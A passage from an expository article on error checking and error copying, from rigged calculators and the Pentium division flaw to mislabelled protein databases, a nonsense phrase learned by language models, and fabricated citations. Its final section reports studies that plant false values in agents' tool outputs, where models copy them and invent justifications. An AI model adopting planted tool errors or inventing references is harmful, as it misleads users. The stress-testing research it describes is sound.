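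| A train journey for under £50 | Add up the fares | Whether the fares are right, and whether there is a cheaper journey |
| The year a book came out | None | Whether the year is right |

The last case differs from the others because a book's title does not determine its year, so the question contains nothing to test the answer against. A user who has the matrices A and B can test C without any other source, because A and B determine their product.

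Suppose a search tool gives 1642 as the year of Briggs's *Arithmetica logarithmica*, swapping two digits of the correct year, 1624. No arithmetic will reveal the mistake. An agent can reject 1642 if it has information that Vlacq read the book in 1625, but that information has to come from somewhere else and could itself be wrong. If the tool had returned 1623, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

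## 1980 to 2021: faulty calculators, chips and duplicate programs

After calculators replaced printed tables, users could easily check many of the answers in their heads, but the checks helped only the people who did them. To test whether users checked, researchers rigged calculators to give wrong answers.

### Students with a rigged calculator

Reys and colleagues (1984) and Glasgow and Reys (1998) used rigged calculators to see how far people who were good with numbers would defer to the machine. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) used the method in three experiments with American university students, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program.

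In the first experiment, 240 students solved six problems with an on-screen calculator. For half the students, it added 15% to two answers. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or gave the correct answer instead of the one shown. In the second experiment, with 120 students, the calculator added 120% to the same two answers, reversed the sign of a third and added 3 to a fourth.

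| Experiment | Calculation | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, among those who used the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| First | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Second | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| Second | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Second | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
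| Second | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

The answer to the first subtraction cannot be 60, because it must end in 2 (4 − 2 = 2). Nearly four in five of the students who used the calculator showed no suspicion. When the researchers asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator mentioned a doubt about it.

Students with better general number skills caught more errors in all three experiments. Making the calculator wait four seconds before answering did not help. Making the errors larger helped mainly when the problem described a familiar situation. Half the students in the second experiment saw the subtraction as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942, where an answer of 114 looks odd in a way it doesn't for a bare subtraction. Few people have a similar sense of what 6,766 ÷ 12 should be, which may be why so many accepted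 an answer more than twice the correct one.

In the third experiment, 122 students could win a gift card for doing well. They scored higher on the other mathematics questions than the earlier students had, but were no more likely to suspect the calculator. Across the three experiments, the researchers found no sign that students who caught the first error used the calculator less on later problems.

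The article seems to contain a copying error. For the division problem in the third experiment, it reports 28 of 94 students, which is 30%, but gives the percentage as 38.30%. That percentage is correct for 36 of 94, the count for 0.5 × 0.9 in the same experiment.

### Five missing entries in the Pentium

In 1993 Intel released the Pentium, a processor that sometimes divided wrongly because of errors in a table built into the chip. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and worked out the table's contents from the pattern of its transistors (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

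The Pentium used the table to guess the next digit of the answer in a long division. Someone who divides 4,350 by 150 on paper finds that 150 goes into 435 twice, with 135 left over, and then into 1,350 nine times, which gives 29. The Pentium's guesses could be rougher because its method allowed negative digits. If the first guess is 3, the remainder is 435 − 450 = −15, so the next digit is −1, and 30 − 1 is again 29.

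Because the guess did not have to be exact, the chip could look it up in a table, using the first few binary digits of the divisor and the remainder. The chip worked in base four, with digits from −2 to 2, and the table had 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Later digits cannot correct an error of 2, because together they can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or two thirds of a unit in that digit's place.

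Only about one random division in 9 billion went wrong, even though five of the table's 2,048 entries were bad, because the chip reached those entries only after an unlikely series of carries in its additions. When a division did go wrong, the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

In a statement quoted in Willamette University's *The Pentium Problem*, Intel blamed a faulty script for omitting the entries when it loaded the table into the chip's circuit. Shirriff doubts this because all 16 missing entries he found, 11 of them harmless, lie where a wrongly placed boundary line would cut them off. There is no reason a copying fault would follow that line. *The Pentium Problem* also mentions a claim that someone had wrongly proved the entries unnecessary, which could have produced the same pattern.

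Intel repaired the table by putting a 2 in every unused position on that side, which left no blanks for the chip to reach. This was simpler than adding the missing entries, and the new table also needed about a third fewer rows of circuitry.

### How Thomas Nicely found the fault

Intel's own testers noticed the fault in 1994, and the company corrected new chips without telling customers. Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found it independently that year. He recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) that he was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. As a check, his program also counted primes so that he could compare the totals with published ones. It calculated every reciprocal twice, first with the processor's own division and then to many more decimal places with separate software.

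On 13 June Nicely's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He searched about 3,000 lines of code and found that his compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor, was producing errors. For a while he thought this was the cause, but in October the sum from his Pentium differed from the sum from an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain.

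Nicely's second way of calculating the reciprocals had not clearly revealed the problem. The two methods were less independent than they looked, because the high-precision software relied in places on the processor's ordinary arithmetic. Its results were therefore slightly wrong too, and the two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected.

He narrowed the search to one pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. Then he changed one part of the system at a time. The error appeared on a second Pentium with another manufacturer's circuit board, in a different programming language and in a spreadsheet. It did not appear on a 486 with the same type of internal connections. On 22 October he got the wrong answer from a Pentium on display in an office supply shop, and was then certain that the processor was at fault.

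Comparing any number of Pentiums with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they were all missing the same table entries. The comparison with the 486 revealed it because that chip divided by a different method and had no such table.

### Multiplying the answer back

The worst known case is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which the engineer Tim Coe discovered:

| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
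|---|---|---|
| Quotient | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |
| Quotient × 3,145,727 | 4,195,835 | 4,195,579 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 256 |

A rough estimate does not reveal the error, because it is consistent with both the correct and the faulty quotient. Repeating the division on the same chip does not reveal it either, because the chip gives the same wrong answer every time. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor does, because multiplication does not use the faulty division table. The result should be the original number, but for this division a faulty Pentium gives a result that is 256 too small.

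Nicely advises anyone who writes this test as a program to switch off the compiler's optimizations. Because *x* − *y*(*x*/*y*) should always be zero, an optimizing compiler might replace the whole calculation with 0, and the faulty chip would then pass the test without doing the division.

A 95% chance of finding an error would require about 27 billion random divisions. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt gave the Pentium's maximum speed as two million divisions a second. At that speed, the divisions would take just under four hours, plus the time for the multiplications. Testers could therefore have found the fault in a finished chip within a day or so, without a second processor. A test with well-chosen numbers would be faster. Edelman (1996) describes one by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on the boundaries in the division method, where mistakes are most likely.

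### The dispute over how often it mattered

Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) put it at once every 24 days:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days |

(Nine million days is closer to 25,000 years, but the difference hardly matters here.) IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, and its estimate of the number of divisions was 4,200 times Intel's, so they disagreed mostly about how much dividing people did. IBM assumed 15 minutes of continuous spreadsheet calculation a day, at nearly 5,000 divisions a second.

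The two companies also disagreed about which numbers people divide by. Intel assumed that all patterns of binary digits were equally likely. IBM pointed out that ordinary decimal arithmetic often produces risky divisors. On a computer, 4.1 − 1.1 comes to 2.9999999999999996, because neither 4.1 nor 1.1 has an exact binary form. The result contains a long run of binary ones, which makes it a risky divisor, although the screen may show it as 3.

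IBM's example was a tax calculation in which the Pentium gave annual pay of $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67. IBM also made a slip in the example. It calculates the divisor as 1.8749999925 but uses 1.874999925 in the next line, with one 9 missing. The correct answer to the nearest cent is the same with either number.

Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports an independent study by Pratt, who found rates ranging from one error in 40 billion divisions to one in a few thousand. The rate depended mostly on what the user was calculating, but Intel and IBM had both looked for a single rate for a typical user. IBM also had a commercial interest, since it made a competing processor.

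Nicely thought Intel's estimate was more realistic. About a million people had used Pentiums for over a year before the fault became public, and he knew of nobody else who had noticed it. He also left faulty chips in two public computers at his workplace for five years and offered a reward for an error that arose in ordinary use, but nobody collected it. This is good evidence that the fault did little visible harm, but weaker evidence that errors were rare. Students had accepted answers 15% too large, so users could easily have missed an error in the ninth digit.

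At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy. It gave in and offered everyone a replacement after IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. The recall cost $475 million, though Nicely thought the fault was not worth more than $100 million to correct. The Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker suggested that the outcry was great because customers could easily reproduce the error. Anyone with a Pentium could enter Coe's division and see the wrong answer, much as anyone with a copy of Taylor's tables could look up a misprint.

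### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Nicely recommended doing critical calculations in two entirely different ways. Engineers had already applied this idea to software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

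*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

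The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. They compared the results with those of a further program that had already gone through several million tests. The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But they failed together far too often. The expected numbers below follow from the programs' individual failure rates:

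| Programs that failed on the same case | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

More than one program failed in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed at once. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence for these programs. The early analysis found that the common faults involved programs from both universities, which counts against the explanation that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits.

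Four of the 27 students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. The cosines of 0° and 0.1° are 1 and 0.9999985, so a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal. More than one student made a mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at the chosen point is either 0° or 180°, and these students forgot one of the two.

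About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests catch one person's random slips more easily than misunderstandings that many people share. If so, testing improves each program, but the faults that remain are more likely to be shared between programs.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, with too little testing and no strict rules for communication, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They said their own experiment, with six programs and a more disciplined process, had given different results. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only two were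 identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can also make programs fail together if they lie on the paths the programs take for the same difficult input. The UCLA instructions ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA figures even fit the idea that shared faults survive testing. Before acceptance, 2 of 82 faults were identical, and afterwards 2 of 11 were.

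The best answer to the critics was a repeat of the experiment, in which a group led by NASA tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The programmers had used a process close to the one at UCLA, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group. Casual student work therefore cannot explain the result by itself, although the NASA programs also came from a university project.

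Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs fail but give different answers, the system has no majority and returns nothing, which Joseph did not count as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson counted it as a failure because a control program must produce an answer. Which definition is better depends on whether the system has a safe fallback. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed by too much, because the crew could still fly and land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. In both cases disagreement triggered a safe response, so the danger came only from programs that agreed on the same wrong answer.

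### What the extra versions gained

Shared failures reduced the benefit of voting but did not remove it. For the 27 programs, the average failure rates per million cases were:

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 700 |
| Three programs and a majority vote | 40 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting made the system about 17 times as reliable, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures from 6,000 to 200 per million. It helped much less in an earlier UCLA experiment, where single programs failed in 27% of cases and groups of three in 20%. Even if programs with a 27% failure rate failed independently, at least two out of three would fail in about 18% of cases.

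A gain of this size may justify the cost for some systems but cannot support claims of near-perfect reliability. Engineers usually take the American aviation authority's limit on catastrophic failures to be one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at that level. Knight and Leveson also point out that hardly anyone had checked whether the money for extra versions would do more good if spent on better testing.

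For a long time, cost was a major obstacle to the method. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. But if a single model writes every version, they may all contain the same mistakes, and the shared model would be a more obvious common cause than anything that linked the 27 students.

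### Processors that fail one at a time

The Pentium's fault was in its design, so every early chip had it. In 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) described individual processors that had passed the usual tests but got certain calculations wrong, with no error message. *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores (the separate calculating units on a processor) per several thousand machines.

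In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing data to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program that unpacked files used this kind of calculation to work out their sizes. When the core returned 0, the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, so a test that used that calculation instead would have missed the fault.

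Google's engineers began investigating after staff repeatedly traced corrupted data to the same machines. Google and Facebook both screened their machines by running calculations with known answers. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, roughly one in a thousand. Screening takes computing time from other work and misses any fault that the test numbers do not trigger. Running every calculation on two machines would catch most of these errors, since two processors are unlikely to have the same defect, but it would about double the computing bill.

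A check run on the faulty core can miss the error even when the method is sound. One of Google's cores encrypted data wrongly and made a matching mistake when decrypting it. Decrypting the data on that core therefore returned the original, but decrypting it on any other machine produced gibberish.

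## 2000 to 2026: copied errors in databases and on the web

A wrong entry in a public database can spread further than the errors of a faulty processor, which affect only the work run on it. Other databases copy the entry, and programs use it to label new ones. Molecular biologists have studied this kind of copying since about 2000. They have an advantage over Babbage because many of their records are dated.

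### How a wrong label spreads among proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Laboratories can read the genes that encode proteins much faster than they can find out what the proteins do. GenBank, a public archive, holds over 2.5 billion genetic sequences, according to *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022). For most proteins, nobody has done an experiment, so a program looks for a similar sequence that already has a label, such as the name of a chemical reaction, and copies the label.

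Copying a label from a similar protein often works, because similar proteins usually share an ancestor and may still do the same job. But a reaction can depend on a few amino acids. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes a protein labeled as a known enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction). It has a histidine at position 166, where that enzyme needs a lysine, so it probably does something else.

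Copying a label that was itself copied adds to the risk. If protein B matches protein A at 70% of positions, and C matches B at 70%, C may match A at only 40%. C can still end up with A's label, and C's entry may not mention A.

A wrong label can also cause a false alarm. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that put a correctly labelled protein in the wrong class, with a calculated probability of 1, because a similar protein had the wrong label. Once the researchers corrected that label, the program classified the first protein correctly.

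### A model of how the errors build up

In 2002 Walter Gilks and four colleagues published a probabilistic model of these chains of wrong labels. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended it to databases arranged in levels. A simplified version shows the main effect with three quantities:

- *p*, the share of existing labels that are wrong
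- *e*, the chance that copying a correct label produces a wrong one, because the two proteins do different jobs
- *x*, the share of new labels that come from experiments, which the model treats as always right

A copied label is right only if its source was right and the copying added no error. The share of new labels that are wrong is therefore

(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]

Suppose that a database starts with 10,000 labels, of which 1% are wrong. It then doubles repeatedly, every new label is a copy (*x* = 0), and *e* stays at 5%:

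| Labels in the database | Wrong among the newest half | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | – | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 40,000 | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| 80,000 | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| 320,000 | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| 10,240,000 | 25.1% | 23.1% |

The program's results get worse even though it works as well as ever. In the last doubling, about 84% of the wrong new labels came from entries that were already wrong, so a better program would have helped little by then. Experiments help more, but if one new label in ten came from an experiment, the share of wrong labels would still climb towards 31%.

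These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out corrections. It also assumes that the source of each copy is random, whereas real errors cluster among related proteins.

### What biologists found when they checked

Schnoes and colleagues tested 7,255 labels in four databases against 37 enzyme families already well characterized by experiments. They checked whether each protein's sequence fitted the family and contained the amino acids that the reaction requires. Later experiments on 27 other proteins agreed with this method in 26 cases.

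Three of the databases, NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, relied largely on automatic labelling. The average share of wrong labels varied greatly between groups of related families:

| Group of enzyme families | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |

In the worst group, the average error rate was over 60%, and in 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. About 85% of the errors in NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed, like labeling a blurred photograph of a big cat "leopard".

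The fourth database, Swiss-Prot, employs people to review its entries. Its average error rate was at or near zero for four of the six groups. Part of this advantage probably arises because Swiss-Prot favours the most-studied proteins. It still shared some errors with the other databases. For example, a soybean protein carried the same wrong label in NR and Swiss-Prot, although an experiment had shown its actual function.

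Many entries in the three databases are identical, including their labels, so the similar rates for enolases do not mean that the same mistakes arose separately in each. A biologist who looked up a protein in all three might be reading copies of a single label.

The share of new NR sequences with wrong labels rose from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues chose protein families that are hard to tell apart, so these rates probably overstate the problem for proteins in general.

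Other estimates depend heavily on where the labels came from. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to a database at known rates, measured how much its predictions worsened, and used the results to estimate how many errors were already there. They put the error rate at 49% for labels based on similarity and 13% to 18% for the others. *Curation Accuracy of Model Organism Databases* found only 10 errors in 633 facts that specialists had entered by hand from published papers. The check compared each entry with its source paper, so it would miss an error in the paper itself.

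*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports the most direct test, laboratory experiments on 122 sequences from one enzyme class, and infers that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be mislabeled.

A review of these errors can also introduce a new one. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* cites the 37-family study as finding wrong labels in up to 80% of some enzyme *superfamilies*, the larger groups that contain families. In the study, the figures above 80% are for single families, and the highest average for a superfamily is 63%.

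### A nonsense phrase that reached language models

*Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a confusion about which enzymes release ammonia and which release urea. The confusion spread from databases into scientific papers and from papers into databases, so a reader who checked one against the other could have found support for the mistake.

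Electron microscopy is a real technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged it on the discussion site PubPeer in November 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several more papers, mostly with authors from Iran. He suspected that the phrase came from a two-column article published in 1959, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read across both columns would have joined the words.

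ZME Science also reports that the phrase seems to have arisen a second time, in a different context. It was probably a mistranslation of the Persian for "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost the same.

In 2025 researchers at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) looked for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in language models. One of them, Kevin Witzenberger, says in Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that GPT-3 produced it and older models did not. The phrase also appeared in the output of Claude 3.5, a model from another company. The team concluded that it had probably entered through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) says the archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes and is one of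 the most important sources of AI training data.

It is harder to establish whether models have passed the phrase back into papers. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it cannot have written the papers that the chemist flagged that month. A later paper could have taken the phrase from a model, an earlier paper or another bad translation, and the three words alone aren't enough to tell which.

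### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to detect, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Misprints and gaps in the catalogues always leave some real references unmatched. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers attribute the increase to language models. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in four collections in 2025.

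Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. About 79% of those in manuscripts submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In a group of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Other counts also show fabricated references increasing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in *The Lancet* that found them in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that fabricated references at one computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

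Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and their method can indeed miss two kinds of false reference. It checks only titles, so it would accept a reference in *Testing Our Foundations* that has a real title but entirely false authors. It also accepts a title it cannot find if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference can pass if enough other papers copy it.

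### When five pages are one source

A search tool can mislead in the same way by returning several pages that all derive from one. Four clues help a reader to find out:

- **Dates.** A page cannot have copied from a later one. But a site may change a page's date when it updates the text, and some pages have no date.
- **Citations.** Links and credits may lead back to a common source, though the trail often stops at a page that names none.
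- **Identical wording.** *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) treats two identical sentences as likely to share a history. Short stock phrases are weaker evidence.
- **Shared mistakes.** These are often the best clue, as they were with the six errors from Vlacq. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative" that automatic copying had spread.

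An agent that searches for "vegetative electron microscopy" might get five pages that all call the phrase a "digital fossil" in AI systems. Two are posts that quote *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), the QUT researchers' article in The Conversation. The third is a list of links that quotes ScienceAlert's *A Strange Phrase Keeps Turning Up in Scientific Papers, But Why?* (2025). The fourth is Freethink's article. The fifth is *AI training data glitch causes nonsensical phrase*, a summary on Feedbagel with El Masri's byline.

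| Page | Date | Clue | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 16 April 2025 | Links to the article it quotes | The Conversation |
| Second post | 18 April 2025 | Same wording, with a credit | The Conversation |
| List of links | 2 May 2025 | Same wording, but credits ScienceAlert | The Conversation's earlier text |
| Freethink | Not needed | Interviews Witzenberger and credits QUT with the term "digital fossil" | The QUT researchers |
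| Feedbagel summary | Not needed | Quotes a sentence from the same opening | The Conversation |

The five websites credit at least three different sources, but all five pages rest on the work of one research team. If each page independently had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. With a single origin, the chance that all five are wrong is still one in ten.

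The Feedbagel summary also contains a new mistake. It says that the term "originated as an error in AI training data", but the term was in print before GPT-3 existed. A reader could easily get that impression from The Conversation's headline, which says the researchers traced the phrase to a glitch in training data. If other pages repeat the mistake, they probably got it from that headline or from a summary like this one.

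More pages about the same research would not help the agent much. It could check the explanation of the phrase's origin against the 1959 article, but someone would have to run GPT-3 again to check the claim about that model. Rewording also makes copies harder to recognize, because a language model that paraphrases a page can remove the identical sentences and spelling mistakes while keeping the false claim.

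### Correcting copies that belong to someone else

A publisher can correct its own page, but the copies belong to other people, and it may not know where they are. Even within one archive, the right to make changes can be limited. Goudey and colleagues explain that only the person who submitted a GenBank record can correct it. RefSeq, which relabels selected GenBank sequences, owns its versions and can update them, so an error may be corrected in one database but remain in the other. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong labels they had identified in NR, 96% had not changed.

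Old errors also keep spreading to new entries. Promponas and colleagues traced one wrong label from May 2010 into entries that scientists submitted between November 2012 and April 2014. They recommended giving the programs that assign labels a blacklist, which would stop further copying even where nobody can correct the original.

Copied errors are easier to find in databases that keep their old versions. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, followed individual sentences through past releases of Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. More than 8,000 sentences had remained in other entries after curators removed them from the entries where they first appeared. In a sample of 122, about 30% were wrong, and another 35% were inconsistent with the updated entry but not wrong about the biology. One claim about a bacterial protein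 stayed in a second entry for three years after curators removed it from the first.

This method gives curators a list of possible errors, and they still have to check each one. It also depends on a complete archive. Nobody kept the first eight versions of Swiss-Prot, so Bell and colleagues could not trace the oldest sentences to their origin. Recording where each annotation came from would make much of this tracing unnecessary. Some databases attach a code to each label that shows whether it came from an experiment or from similarity, and Schnoes and colleagues wanted more databases to do this.

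The usual remedy for an error in a scientific paper is a retraction notice, in which the journal tells readers not to rely on the article. The notice helps people who open the original, and software can check for it before citing the paper. But it doesn't change a database entry or web page that repeated the claim, and someone at the journal must first accept that there was an error. Retraction Watch reports, for example, that the publisher Elsevier defended the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

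A trained language model has no entry for a curator to correct. Its developer can remove the phrase from the next model's training data or block it in the output, but anyone running the old model without that block can still get the phrase.

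## 2024 to 2026: what AI agents do when a tool returns a wrong answer

Nobody can correct every copied error before an agent retrieves it, so it matters how the agent handles a wrong value. Since 2024, researchers have studied this by planting false values in tool outputs and checking whether those values reach the agent's final answer.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the output of a broken calculator. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and put a false result into the prompt. For (2 + 3) × 5, which equals 25, the false result could have one wrong digit (21), digits added or missing (205), or the wrong sign (−25).

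The models often copied the false result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved without a calculator. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half of the outputs were correct:

| Model | Right answers with the broken calculator | Right decisions to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% |
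| Command-R | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 92% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last column, so the two columns are not directly comparable. But GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least 58% of the false outputs to reach 79%, although it had given the right answer to only 23% of the same equations. Models could often recognize a wrong output but still not give the right answer, even when they could have solved the equation with no calculator in the prompt.

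The models' rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. They also rejected far fewer false outputs when the correct answer was above a million.

### Three tools with false returns

The 14 newer models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 made their own calls to a web search, a sub-agent or a code executor, whereas the five 2024 models did not call the calculator themselves.

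For web search, another language model rewrote the real results to support a false answer. An agent that looked up the German chancellor might find pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had left office. In other versions the pages gave the number 11, which is the answer to a different question, or the invented name Teslan Fengrave.

The sub-agent summarized papers and novels. In one version of each summary, a false claim replaced a true one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described it as using convolution instead of attention. In the other version, a false claim was added to the true ones.

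The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the code executor's output by a fixed factor, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.15, an output of 5,265 becomes 6,054.75 or 4,578.26, or the negative of either.

The adoption rate is how often the false content appears in the agent's final answer, counting only cases in which the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages for the 14 models were:

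| Tool | False return | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or an implausible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
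| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents adopted invented names and implausible numbers about three times as often as they adopted answers that belonged to other questions. An invented name is at least the right kind of answer to a question about a chancellor, and the model has no memory of that name that could contradict the search result.

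No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the slightly wrong calculations but 67.7% of the plausible but false search answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for those search answers, at 41.1%.

Agents adopted false answers more often about facts that change quickly (76.6%) than about facts that never change (59.7%). This difference almost disappeared on questions the models could answer without a tool, where false answers replaced correct ones 56.1% and 53.9% of the time. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a search.

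Wrong signs explain much of the lower adoption rate for calculations. Agents adopted the false number 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign and was wrong by a factor of up to 2, but 14.7% of the time when it had the wrong sign. They also adopted it less often for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to estimate.

### When following the tool makes sense

It can be reasonable for an agent to replace its own correct answer with a tool's wrong one. Suppose a code executor is wrong once in 1,000 calls, a model is wrong on 15% of calculations, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the executor is right about 99% of the time. An agent that knew only these rates should follow the executor, and so would accept every wrong answer the tool returned in an experiment like this one.

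This defence is weaker when the tool's output looks wrong. A search result that gives 11 as the German chancellor cannot be right, however reliable the search engine usually is. The defence is also weaker for calculations that are easy for the model, because its error rate on them is well below its average.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that outside evidence can fix a weakly supported answer but can also overwrite a correct, strongly supported one. The damage was concentrated where the model's own answer had more support than the tool could be expected to provide. An agent that trusts a tool equally on every question would therefore trust it too little on some and too much on others.

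*ToolGate* (2026) reports a much lower figure from agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before it called a tool, and the tool's output was wrong. The agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). Nobody had designed these outputs to mislead, and the agent could compare them with the image.

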